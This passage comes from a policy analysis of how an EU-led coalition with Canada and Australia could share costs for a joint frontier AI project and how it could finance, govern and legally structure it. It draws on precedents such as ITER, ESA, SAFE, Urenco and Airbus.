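| EU | 418 | 120 | 425 | 417 | 24 |
| – Germany | 102 | 29 | 91 | 110 | 27 |
| – France | 66 | 19 | 66 | 54 | 25 |
| – Italy | 50 | 14 | 53 | 38 | 26 |
| – Other 24 members | 200 | 58 | 215 | 215 | 23 |
| Canada | 43 | 12 | 42 | 36 | 24 |
| Australia | 39 | 11 | 33 | 47 | 26 |

Every remaining member's bill rises by 40 per cent under the GDP key and by about 43 per cent under the key that counts population. It rises by only 34 per cent under the debt-adjusted key, because Britain and Japan would have paid less under it to begin with. France and Germany would then be paying the equivalent of roughly a quarter of their defence budgets each year while also trying to meet NATO's higher target.

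Since the EU would pay 84 per cent of the core's bill, the hardest negotiation would be among its members. The EU funds most of its ordinary budget in proportion to national income and gives rebates to several of the richer members, including Germany and the Netherlands. Governments would probably start from that arrangement and argue about the rebates.

Members would also have to decide which costs to share. Governments would spend Leicht's $80 billion on measures for their own voters. If each country paid for its own measures, the common bill would fall to $420 billion, and Germany's share in the full coalition to $61 billion. If the members pooled the money, countries with cheap electricity would subsidise households in countries where it is expensive.

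### Paying in kind

Governments often prefer to contribute equipment or services instead of cash, because the money then goes to their own companies. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is the largest test of this approach. The EU covers about 45 per cent of its construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States cover about 9 per cent each. Most of the contributions are components, which each member orders from its own industry through a national agency.

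ITER's members agreed on a value for each component at the start, in a special unit of account. A member receives that credit when it delivers, whatever the component really cost. It pays for any overrun itself, so it has a reason to control its spending. This system also means nobody can add up the true price. ITER's managers put it above €20 billion, while the US Department of Energy estimated $65 billion in 2018, a figure the managers rejected.

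When the governments signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost around €5 billion and the first experiments to begin in 2016. Under the plan managers presented in July 2024, research starts in 2034 and operation with full fusion fuel in 2039, at an extra cost of about €5 billion.

Payment in kind explains only some of this, since ITER is also the first machine of its type and the pandemic slowed it. But several members wanted experience with the same technology, so they divided up parts that one supplier could have made. Europe and Japan both built the largest magnets, and six members produced superconducting material for them. Sections of the reactor's steel vessel arrived from South Korea with edges too uneven to weld as planned, and cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. The central organisation had to repair and assemble these parts, but it had little power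 over the agencies that had ordered them. In 2015 a new director general, Bernard Bigot, obtained more authority over the agencies and a central fund to pay for design changes.

A data centre should be easier, because it is mostly standard equipment that many companies know how to install. But a late building would still delay the use of the chips meant for it, and delays harm this project far more than they harm a physics experiment.

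#### What could count, and at what price

Data centre sites are the most natural contribution in kind. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that host countries could finance their own infrastructure. Buildings, cooling and grid connections make up about a third of a site's cost, or $90–100 billion in Leicht's budget. Members could credit a host with what a commercial builder would charge, minus a deduction for each month of delay. They have less reason to pay for the land, since the host keeps the tax revenue and jobs.

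At American prices, running one gigawatt for a year takes about $730 million of electricity. Even if Canada supplied all 5.5 gigawatts free, its credit would be $4 billion a year, well under half of its $10.7 billion yearly share in the core coalition. Getting power early is worth more than getting it cheaply, and members could reward early supply through the deductions for delay.

Computing time on public machines is easy to price, because companies rent out the same chips. The GPU-hours that European governments may give the EFAI laboratory, for example, are worth about $2 each. Governments should get much less credit for hours scattered over many small machines, and credit for all hours should fall each year as the chips age.

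The Netherlands could not easily contribute chip-making equipment. ASML, a private Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but it sells them to chip factories. The project would buy finished chips, so it would have no use for the machines. Leicht wants the coalition to threaten to withhold this equipment if Washington blocks the project's chips. Withholding it could cost ASML a lot of revenue, and the Dutch government would reasonably ask the other members to share the loss.

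South Korea's memory chips are different because every advanced AI chip needs them. If each rack of Nvidia's next generation needs $2 million of memory, a 5.5-gigawatt project would need about $39 billion worth, more than South Korea's $30 billion share under the GDP key. The government would have to buy the memory from Samsung and SK Hynix at market prices, so contributing memory instead of cash would save it nothing, but the money would stay in the country. Nvidia would also have to agree to build its systems with memory the customer supplied.

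Even with generous rules, members would have to pay a large part of the bill in cash. Chips and other computing hardware, staff, acquisitions, rented compute and foreign coding agents make up about $300 billion of Leicht's budget. If a member contributed only a site and some electricity, the others would have to pay for all of these.

### Geographic return

Members that pay cash usually want some of it back in contracts. The European Space Agency (ESA) has made this a rule, which it calls geographic return. Its members pay for the science programme in proportion to national income and choose how much to put into most other programmes, such as rockets and Earth observation. In November 2025 they promised a record €22.1 billion for the following three years, of which Germany promised about €5 billion. ESA then tries to give each country's companies a matching share of the work:

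return coefficient = share of contracts ÷ share of funding

A coefficient of 1 means that a country's companies received work in proportion to what it paid. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so catering and construction count for less than high-technology work. If a country's coefficient falls too low, ESA steers later contracts towards its companies.

Ministers insist on the rule because it lets them tell their parliaments that space spending supports domestic jobs. Small countries also use it to build up space companies that would lose to French, German and Italian ones in open competition. ESA's members can opt out of funding most of its programmes, but they raised their total contributions by about 30 per cent between 2022 and 2025. That is some evidence that the rule helps to bring in money, though fear of Russia and doubts about America probably helped more.

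The rule makes production slower and more expensive. Mario Draghi recommended phasing it out in his 2024 report to the European Commission on competitiveness, arguing that it fragments the industry, duplicates capacity and sends work to companies that are not the most competitive. Critics often cite the Ariane 6 rocket, whose suppliers are spread over 13 countries and which first flew in 2024, four years late. It is hard to establish how much the rule is to blame, because nobody knows what the rocket would have cost without it.

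ESA has started to try the reverse order, which it calls fair contribution. It holds a competition first, and governments then adjust their funding to match what their companies won. It has used a version of this for a programme to support new private rocket makers. Members promised the programme a little over €900 million in 2025, and most of the money came from the countries where the shortlisted companies are based. Fair contribution removes the pressure to invent work for every member, but it also gives a country without a strong bidder little reason to pay.

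CERN uses a milder rule. According to its *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, CERN calculates the same kind of coefficient and labels a country "poorly balanced" if its coefficient for supply contracts is below 1. If a company from such a country bids slightly above the lowest price, it may get the chance to match that price. This gives the country a better chance of winning the contract without making CERN pay more.

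The AI project could spend a much smaller share of its budget with its members' companies than ESA, which spends most of its budget that way. CERN defines a product's origin as the place where it was made or last substantially transformed, and by that test the project's largest purchase would benefit Taiwan and whoever assembled the servers. Only about $110 billion of Leicht's budget would go on buildings, power and grid work that members' companies could do. Germany's exact share of that would be $16 billion, or 22% of the $72 billion it paid.

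Members might therefore demand computing sites instead. Dividing 5.5 gigawatts in proportion to GDP would give Germany 0.8 gigawatts, Australia 0.3 and Estonia about 7 megawatts. Estonia's share would be too small to be useful for training. The project would do better to build a few large sites and ask the host countries to pay more, as happens under ESA's fair contribution and as happened with NATO's pipelines. Members without a site would pay less but would have to trust a guarantee of access to a model that does not yet exist.

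## Raising the money and getting it back

Once a government had agreed its share, it could give the project money, lend to it, buy shares in it, guarantee its loans, or pay in advance for its services. The choice would affect when a loss appeared in the public accounts more than who bore it. Taxpayers would carry nearly all the risk in every case, because the project would have no customers in its first years.

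The accounts still matter, because budget rules apply to the deficit and debt as statisticians measure them. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, decides what counts towards each for EU members, and other rich countries follow similar rules. If governments control an organisation and its sales cover less than half of its costs, statisticians treat it as part of government and count its debts as public debt. The project's sales would fall below that threshold for years, so its debts would count as public debt.

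An organisation that several states own under a treaty can stay out of their national accounts, but only if it is more than a shell. In 2011 Eurostat counted the debts of the euro area's first rescue fund as debts of the countries that guaranteed them. The fund's successor, the European Stability Mechanism, has its own capital and management, and its debts do not count as its members'.

| Instrument | Who bears a loss | Deficit and debt | Time to first money | Example |
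|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants | Each country's taxpayers | Both rise on payment | Months | CERN, ESA |
| Joint EU debt, spent as grants | All EU members, through the EU budget | Neither rises until members repay | About a year | Pandemic recovery fund |
| Joint EU debt, passed on as loans | The country that borrows | Its debt rises at once, its deficit when it spends | About a year | SAFE |
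| Multilateral bank | Members, first through paid-in capital | Paid-in capital adds to debt, callable capital to neither | A year or more | Defence bank |
| Parallel national loans | Each lender | Debt rises, and the deficit too if the lender expects a loss | Six months | G7 loans to Ukraine |
| Guarantees | The guarantor | Usually neither, until a lender claims | Weeks | Pandemic business loans |
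| Public shares | Governments as owners | Debt rises, and usually the deficit | Months | Airbus, TSMC |
| Advance purchase | The buyer, if nothing arrives | Debt rises on payment, the deficit on delivery | Months | Covid vaccines |

### Grants and joint borrowing

Grants are the simplest instrument, but most parliaments vote on them every year, while an AI developer has to sign much longer contracts. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic cannot cancel many of these agreements, or must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. Suppliers would want similar commitments from the project, which a government cannot easily make if its funding depends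 on next year's budget vote.

The EU's pandemic recovery fund avoided this problem by securing the right to borrow the whole sum at the start. EU leaders planned to give out €390 billion of the original €750 billion as grants and lend the rest. Eurostat records the debt behind the grants as the EU's own, so it does not add to any member's national debt, though all members will repay it through the EU budget. Joint debt of this kind would suit an AI project, because the benefits of a shared model don't divide neatly by country. But the EU first had to raise the limit on what it may collect from its members. All 27 countries had to ratify the change, which took ten months.

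SAFE (Security Action for Europe) is a smaller scheme that the EU adopted more quickly. The EU borrows up to €150 billion and lends it to members for defence purchases. EU governments adopted SAFE on 27 May 2025, according to the European Commission's *SAFE* page, about ten weeks after the Commission proposed it. They used an emergency clause in the EU treaty that requires neither unanimity nor a vote in the European Parliament.

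Paying out the money has taken longer. By 29 October 2026 the EU had approved €130 billion in loans to 19 countries, according to Report.az's *EU opens applications for remaining €21.3 billion in SAFE defense loans* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine* reports that only about €13.5 billion had reached governments. That is 9 per cent of the scheme after 17 months, paid as advances of 15 per cent of each country's loan.

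Governments have also asked for less than the EU offered. Each country repays what it borrows, as ČT24's *Česko dostalo první platbu z unijního obranného nástroje SAFE* explains. Italy cut its request from €14.9 billion to €8 billion, and a new Hungarian government cut Hungary's from €16.2 billion to €5.4 billion. The Commission then offered the unused €21.3 billion in a second round. Nine countries applied for about €12.8 billion of it, going by the figures in To Thema Online's *Κύπρος: Ζήτησε επιπλέον χρήματα από το πρόγραμμα SAFE*.

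Germany did not take part in SAFE because it can borrow at least as cheaply on its own. A similar scheme for AI would appeal most to countries that pay high interest, and several of those have little room for more debt. SAFE also lends for defence, on which governments had already promised to spend more, while an AI scheme would lend for something they had not planned to buy.

#### Terms for Canada and Britain

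Only EU members can borrow from SAFE. Other countries with an EU security partnership can join in purchases at their own expense. Their companies can normally supply no more than 35 per cent of a product's components by value, unless their government negotiates better terms.

Canada's leaders wanted closer ties with the EU because relations with Washington had soured, and in December 2025 they agreed to join SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Canada could use EU loans for next-gen warplane, submarine purchases*). Canada agreed to pay a fee of about €10 million. EU governments formally concluded the agreement, which covers Canadian companies and products, in June 2026 (Ukrinform, *Канада отримала доступ до кредитів SAFE*). Britain's talks on joining collapsed in November 2025, after the Commission reportedly asked for several billion euros.

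An EU loan scheme for AI would probably work the same way. Canada and Australia would pay their shares from their own budgets and then negotiate with the EU over what their companies could supply. The EU would have to borrow the remaining 84 per cent of the core coalition's bill, about $418 billion, which is 2.4 times the size of SAFE.

### A bank, or loans in parallel

A multilateral bank needs less cash from its members because they pay in only part of its capital and promise the rest, known as callable capital, if the bank ever needs it. The bank uses both to back its borrowing and lends out the money. No large development bank has ever had to call on that promise, so finance ministries tend to treat it as almost free.

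Canada has spent 2026 setting up a bank of this kind for defence, the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank. Members would pay in €20 billion of its planned €100 billion capital and leave the rest callable, according to WAM's *Nine countries sign agreement to establish €100 billion defence bank* (2026). Luxembourg, for example, will subscribe €400 million and pay in €80 million.

Eighteen countries sent negotiators to Montreal in March to help set up the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada hosts partners to advance establishment of the Defence, Security and Resilience* (2026). Only nine signed the founding agreement on 30 November: Albania, Belgium, Canada, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine. The bank aims to open in 2027, once its members ratify the agreement, and to get the top credit rating, according to Xinhua's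 *9 countries sign agreement to launch defense bank* (2026).

France, Germany and Britain stayed out of the new defence bank, and governments have offered a little over €4 billion of its €20 billion in paid-in capital, according to Fakti.bg's *Nine countries establish bank to finance defence*. Other countries can still join as founders until 31 January 2027. This is a discouraging precedent for a joint AI project, because defence is a more popular cause than AI and the bank needs only a small fraction of the cash that the AI project would.

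A bank could also finance only part of an AI developer, because it keeps its credit rating by lending to many borrowers who are likely to repay, and the project would be a single borrower with no income. The bank could lend for buildings, power stations and grid connections, which other companies could use if the project closed. These account for roughly $110 billion of Leicht's budget.

The G7 lent to Ukraine without creating a new institution. In June 2024 its leaders agreed to lend about $50 billion. The United States and the EU each took on about $20 billion, and Canada, Britain and Japan shared the rest. Each lent under its own law and on its own timetable, within common terms, and the first large payment followed in December. The same arrangement would let Britain or Japan join the AI project without sharing debt with the EU.

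But from the start, the lenders could be repaid from the income on Russian central bank assets that Western governments had frozen. The AI project has no similar source of repayment. Parallel loans would also make it easy for each lender to stop paying.

### Guarantees, shares and advance purchases

When a government guarantees a loan, a private lender supplies the cash and the government pays only if the borrower cannot. France had such a scheme running within two weeks in March 2020, and banks lent businesses more than €140 billion under it. According to ACTMedia's *Romania and eight other countries signed the founding act* (2026), Romania's finance minister, Alexandru Nazare, argues that one euro of guarantee can attract several euros of private investment.

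That is plausible when lenders have many borrowers and expect most of them to repay. Lenders to a single developer without revenue would want a guarantee on the whole loan, so each euro of guarantee would bring in about one euro of lending. If the government was likely from the start to have to pay out on the guarantee, statisticians could also count the loan as public debt immediately.

Northvolt, a Swedish company that tried to catch up with Asian battery makers, shows how governments can lose money on this kind of project. Germany's federal government and the state of Schleswig-Holstein guaranteed €600 million of its financing. The company went bankrupt in March 2025, and the two governments had to cover the loss.

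Private investors finance AI chips. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The same article describes a worldwide fall in AI shares, as investors doubted that data centres would pay for themselves quickly. The project would be raising money in that market as a weaker borrower than SpaceX.

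Leicht prefers Airbus-style public ownership, in which governments buy shares. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of the starting capital of the chipmaker TSMC in 1987 and still owns about 6 per cent of the company, now one of the world's most valuable.

If a government buys shares as a private investor would, expecting a normal return, statisticians treat the purchase as an exchange of cash for an asset, and the deficit doesn't change. Otherwise they count it as spending. Leicht argues that countries need the project even if it makes no commercial sense. A finance minister who made that argument in parliament would struggle to convince Eurostat that she expected a profit. The classification matters especially in Germany, whose constitutional borrowing limit excludes purchases of financial assets.

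In an advance purchase, governments pay before a product exists. The EU spent about €2.5 billion on deposits for Covid vaccines in 2020, knowing that some of the vaccines might fail. Governments could buy access to the project's models for their ministries and armed forces in the same way. The contracts would help the project borrow, but lenders would look closely at what the contracts required if the project failed to produce a good model.

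### A financing plan for $500 billion

The project's costs would vary from year to year. It would buy companies, compensate recruits for lost shares and rent compute at the start, and pay for most of its chips in the third and fourth years. Leicht gives no timetable, but his budget is consistent with spending about $90 billion in the first year, $100 billion in the second and $155 billion in each of the last two.

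One possible plan, set out below, uses debt for things a lender could sell and shares for everything else. A joint bank with the same structure as the defence bank would lend $100 billion for buildings and power. Private lenders would finance $50 billion of chips, roughly a quarter of the total, under state guarantees. The plan assumes no private money without a guarantee.

| $bn | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
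|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National budgets, for measures to keep voters on side | 10 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 80 |
| Shares that governments buy | 80 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 250 |
| Paid-in capital of the joint bank | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Advance purchases of model access | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Cash from treasuries** | **90** | **100** | **90** | **90** | **370** |
| The bank's own borrowing, backed by callable capital | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
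| Guaranteed private loans and leases | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **Total** | **90** | **100** | **155** | **155** | **500** |
| Interest for a full year on the money raised so far | 4 | 8 | 15 | 22 | |

Treasuries would supply 74 per cent of the money in cash, in fairly even annual payments of about 0.25 per cent of GDP in the full coalition and 0.35 per cent in the core. The other $130 billion could stay out of the national accounts if Eurostat accepted that the bank was independent, but it might not accept this for a bank with a single customer.

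The interest estimate is based on governments borrowing all the cash they contribute and each paying 4.3 per cent, the coalition's average borrowing cost after yields rose during 2026. By the end of the fourth year, members would have paid close to $40 billion in interest.

#### If the project fails in year three

If governments abandoned the project at the end of the third year, they would have spent $280 billion of their own cash and guaranteed another $65 billion of loans. The project would own chips, buildings and power equipment that had cost about $185 billion. Their resale value would depend on why the project had failed.

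If the project's models were poor but other developers still wanted compute, the equipment might sell for two-thirds of its cost, leaving a loss of about $220 billion. xAI offers some precedent. Leicht counts it among the companies struggling to reach the frontier, yet its contract to supply Anthropic with compute from Colossus is worth up to $45 billion through May 2029, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

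If the project failed because the whole AI market had slumped, buyers might pay only a quarter of the original cost, and the loss would be about $300 billion. It would be larger if the project had already placed a non-cancellable order for the fourth year's chips. Both fractions are assumptions, since nobody has tried to sell several gigawatts of used AI data centres at once.

On these figures the full coalition would lose 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of one year's GDP. Germany's share, in proportion to GDP, would be $32–43 billion. About $55 billion of the total would have gone to households and regions, which would keep it. Any guaranteed loans that the sale did not cover would enter the national accounts all at once, probably while governments were explaining the failure to voters.

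### What the leading developers earn

Leicht expects the project to have no business case at first. He suggests that governments treat it as an "expensive investment into a vital defence contractor" that might also succeed commercially. The two leading American developers provide the best evidence of how likely commercial success is.

Anthropic published its accounts in late 2026, before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from leaks and investor presentations. A journalist made its 2025 results public, and Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, treats them as reported, not filed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the third quarter of 2026.

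| $bn | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| Operating loss, 2025 | 8.1 | 20.9 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

The revenues are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. The companies' losses differ far more than this accounting difference could explain. Anthropic almost covered its costs, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a private research firm. OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a higher Financial Times estimate of OpenAI's quarterly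 loss, $13.5 billion.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It also expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That revenue forecast deserves caution because in October OpenAI reported revenue at a yearly rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The rate had not risen by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

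So a frontier model, which both developers have, does not guarantee a profitable company. Anthropic's advantage is that it sells mostly to businesses, which use its models heavily for programming and pay for what they use. But that income is not secure. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its large clients have no long-term contract.

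Developers behind the two leaders earn much less from their models. Mistral, the coalition's most successful developer, said early in 2026 that its revenue had reached a yearly rate of about $400 million, less than Anthropic now earns in three days. xAI has found it worthwhile to rent chips to a competitor. Both cases support Leicht's view that there is little money in being second-best.

### What the project would have to earn

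The project would need about $72 billion of revenue a year to cover interest ($22 billion) and replacement chips ($50 billion). Staff and electricity would raise the figure to $87–92 billion. Repaying the original $500 billion over 30 years would add about $8 billion a year.

The project would need revenue of about $90 billion a year. That is about a third more than Anthropic, the AI company with the highest sales, which earned the equivalent of $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Lockheed Martin, the world's largest defence contractor, had sales of $71 billion in 2024. Spread over the roughly 250 million people who work in the EU, Canada and Australia, $90 billion a year is $30 a month each. By comparison, ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers worldwide, according to PYMNTS.

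The project could earn about what it needs if it sold as well as Anthropic does. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure. Chips and electricity would cost the project $50–58 billion a year, so the same ratio would give it $86–100 billion in revenue. But it would have to use far more of its compute to serve customers than Leicht plans, which would leave less for the research that keeps it at the frontier.

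Revenue would also take time to grow. Anthropic began selling its Claude models in early 2023 and earned $41 million that year, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It will earn about $50 billion in 2026 if its fourth quarter only matches its third. If the project made its first sales in its third year and grew as quickly, it would earn $4.6 billion in its fifth year and $50 billion in its sixth. With costs of about $90 billion a year, including money set aside for new chips, governments would have to provide about another $125 billion in those two years. Their total spending would pass $600 billion before the project came close to paying for itself.

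The project might grow faster than Anthropic did because businesses already know what AI models are for, or more slowly because it would have to win those businesses from established suppliers. Anthropic's growth is among the fastest of any company in history, so assuming the same for a new public developer is generous.

Other income would help only a little. Petropoulos and colleagues proposed a smaller European laboratory that would supplement public money by licensing technology and renting out spare compute. The joint project could do both, but it could not train its own models on compute it was renting out.

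#### Selling the shares

Governments could also recover their money by selling part of the company, as Leicht suggests. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is three times the cost of the project. If failure left the company worth nothing, governments would break even on average with a one-in-three chance of building a company worth as much as Anthropic. If success meant a company worth $500 billion, they would need to be certain of success to break even. Both calculations leave out interest and any money governments put in after the fourth year.

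Governments would also need many years to sell their shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, the largest on record, by selling about 5 per cent of the company. Governments would need about six sales of that size to raise $500 billion. Leicht expects them to sell mainly to European investors, who have much less money to put into technology companies, and to keep enough shares to retain control. Britain took 17 years to sell the stake in Royal Bank of Scotland that it bought during the financial crisis, and recovered about £35 billion of the £45.5 billion it had spent.

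### Favouring the project's models

Sales to the coalition's governments would not bring in enough money. If every public employee in the core coalition, roughly 45 million people, had a $30-a-month subscription, the project would earn about $16 billion a year, less than a fifth of what it needs. This money would also come from the treasuries that paid for the project, so it would be a return only to the extent that it replaced spending on American models.

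The rest would have to come mostly from private companies, which governments could steer towards the project's models, as Leicht suggests. Governments could encourage companies to use them through subsidies or a preference in public contracts, or require it in sectors such as energy and banking. The project would then have privileged access to a market with a GDP of about $27 trillion in the core coalition alone, and its income would give lenders and investors some confidence. Governments have often protected new industries in this way until they could compete.

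AI models differ from most protected products because companies use them to make other things. A worse model would make programmers, engineers and researchers slower in every company that had to use it, including exporters whose American competitors had the best tools. Leicht acknowledges this risk and says the policy would be a disaster if the project's models were poor.

Suppose the best models would add 1 per cent to the core coalition's GDP, or $269 billion a year. This is a cautious figure, as economists' estimates range from less than 1 per cent to about 7 per cent over a decade. If everyone had to use the project's models and these delivered four-fifths of the benefit, the economy would lose $54 billion a year, more than twice the interest on the project's debt. If they delivered 95 per cent, it would lose about $13 billion. Requiring everyone to use somewhat weaker models could therefore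 cost more than the subsidy it replaced, and the loss would not appear in any budget.

The gap would also change from month to month. Leicht himself says that one frontier model helps for about three months before the Americans move ahead. A company that had to use the project's models would need to trust that each new version would keep up. Governments could limit the damage by applying the preference only to uses where losing access would be dangerous, such as defence, power grids and hospitals, but this would also reduce the project's income.

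Leicht hopes that customers outside the coalition would choose the project over unpredictable American suppliers and Chinese ones that many governments distrust. The evidence from 2026 is mixed at best. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent in the quarter after the 19-day June shutdown. That total includes both American and foreign customers, so some foreign ones may have left. But the shutdown clearly did not drive customers away in large numbers, and the project would need to give them another reason to switch.

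## Setting up and governing the joint organisation

Before treasuries could pay for the project, its members would need an organisation that could sign contracts, hire people and own chips. They would have to settle its legal form first, because that largely determines how much say a country outside the EU can have. They would then have to decide who appoints its leaders, which decisions need a vote, where its sites go, who may use its models and who may stop a training run.

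Three proposals answer these questions differently. Leicht wants an organisation structured like a private company, because no other structure has yet produced a frontier model. The Oxford blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, sets out principles and leaves most of the details to the founding governments. Petropoulos and colleagues give a full design for a public institution, with a smaller budget and a research programme centred on trustworthy AI.

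| | Leicht | Abecassis and colleagues | Petropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company with state shareholders | Open | EU joint undertaking |
| Leaders | About seven founders | Appointed leaders who run operations themselves | An executive director and four other directors |
| Governments' role | A "project czar" in each country | Oversight by member states | A board that votes on strategy, with two expert boards to advise it |
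| Sites | Several cities | Fewer core facilities than members | One secure centre, with partner institutions elsewhere |
| Access to models | Members first, outside funders one level below | Shared licences, or licences in proportion to contributions | Open release at first, then tighter control as models become more dangerous |
| Stopping a training run | No rule | No rule | The board approves major increases in scale |

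### Legal form

| Form | Who creates it | Countries outside the EU | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU joint undertaking | EU governments, by qualified majority | Can join, but the EU holds half the votes in EuroHPC | EuroHPC: 10 months to start, 32 to run itself |
| European digital infrastructure consortium | The European Commission, at the request of at least three EU countries | Can join, but EU countries must keep a majority of votes | About a year for one of the first |
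| Treaty organisation | Each member's government and parliament | Equal terms | 14 to 24 months in two recent cases |
| Company | Its shareholders, under one country's law | Equal terms | Weeks to register |

A joint undertaking is a public body that the EU sets up for a research programme, often with companies as partners. It can take public and private money and sell products, and no single EU government can block it. Petropoulos and colleagues commissioned a legal comparison of six institutions, including CERN and the Belgian chip research centre Imec, and this form was the best fit. They were also impressed by EuroHPC, the undertaking that buys Europe's public supercomputers, which started work ten months after the Commission proposed it in January 2018. But the Commission ran it until it became independent in September 2020, 32 months after the proposal.

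EuroHPC has struggled to hire. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the EU's auditors, who found that it recruited only 21 people in 2023, bringing its total to 36. Its founding regulation puts its staff under the EU's civil service rules, where the highest salaries are roughly €300,000 a year. Leicht proposes paying senior researchers at least 14 times as much. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that a new undertaking could set its own terms. It probably could, but EU governments would have to vote for those salaries in public.

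Britain has belonged to EuroHPC since 2024, but only for the part that the EU's Horizon Europe research programme funds. The EU holds half the votes, so no decision can pass against it. An organisation set up like EuroHPC would therefore make Canada and Australia junior partners in a project they were helping to pay for.

The digital infrastructure consortium, or EDIC, has a similar limit. The EU created it at the start of 2023 so that groups of member states could run digital projects together. One of the first, the Alliance for Language Technologies, which the Commission approved in February 2024, aims to develop common European infrastructure, according to EUbusiness. The seven governments behind the European Future AI Initiative plan to put their computing time into an EDIC. The EDIC would be the shareholder of a non-profit European company, which would hire the researchers and choose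 the projects, Libnanews reports. Each country still has to complete its own approval procedure. Separating the public body from the laboratory is sensible because the laboratory can then hire without using civil service contracts.

Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty organisation because it would take years to create. Recent ones have been quicker to create than CERN. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a China-led development bank, had a treaty in force 14 months after its founding memorandum of October 2014. The agency for the British-Italian-Japanese fighter took 24 months. But Leicht estimates that every six months of delay would add $100 billion to the cost, so a 24-month delay would add $400 billion.

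A company is the quickest to set up and can pay what it likes. But its home government could apply export controls to it, as Washington did to Anthropic, and the other shareholders would have no legal protection. EU members would also need the Commission's approval for state aid if they invested on terms no private investor would accept.

Members could combine the last two forms. The 1970 Treaty of Almelo, under which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together, is a good precedent for doing so with a dangerous technology. A company, Urenco, runs the plants commercially, and a committee of the three governments decides unanimously on security and on any transfer of the technology. An AI project could register its company at once and use early grants to hire founders and rent compute while the parliaments considered the treaty. This seems the best arrangement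 for a coalition that includes Canada and Australia. The main risk is that the company might spend billions before a parliament rejected the treaty.

### One company or several

Governments that pay for a project together often let each country's industry keep its own share of the work, as they did when Airbus began. France and Germany each held half of the consortium they formed in December 1970. Spain joined in 1971 with 4.2 per cent, and Britain, which had left the project in 1969, returned in 1979 with 20 per cent. The consortium sold the aircraft, but the partner companies owned the factories and made the parts. Because each partner was both a shareholder and a supplier, it had little reason to show the others what its work really cost.

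Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) credits this cooperation with producing the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. The consortium worked, but by the late 1990s the partners thought it too slow and opaque. The French, German and Spanish companies merged in 2000, and in 2001 Airbus became a single company, with the merged group owning 80 per cent and Britain's BAE Systems 20 per cent.

National divisions continued at Airbus after the merger. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse designed the wiring of the A380 airliner with different versions of the same software, and the cables did not fit. Deliveries slipped by about two years, and in 2006 the parent company expected to lose nearly €5 billion of profit over four years. The parent company also had two chief executives, one French and one German, until 2007.

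An AI project would repeat this mistake if, for example, a French company did the pre-training, a German one the post-training and a Canadian one the safety testing. The stages depend on each other, and researchers revise them together many times before a model is ready. Airbus could survive slow coordination because an airliner sells for decades, whereas a frontier model leads for about three months. Leicht would avoid the problem by buying companies such as Mistral for their staff and data and dissolving their existing structures.

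#### The Franco-German-Spanish fighter

France and Germany began the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The budget was more than €100 billion, according to Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale*. The French company Dassault was to lead on the fighter, and Airbus on the drones that would fly with it and on the "combat cloud", the network connecting them.

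No joint company stood above Dassault and Airbus. After Spain joined, Airbus represented the industries of two of the three countries, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*, so Dassault was leading the work on the fighter although it represented only one. According to Portal Obronny, Dassault wanted effective control and 80 per cent of the project, while Germany expected equal shares. The French and German sides also argued about intellectual property. France was wary of sharing design data and source code, and German companies feared they would learn little without them, according to Báo Mới's *Tương lai nào cho máy bay chiến đấu thế hệ thứ sáu*.

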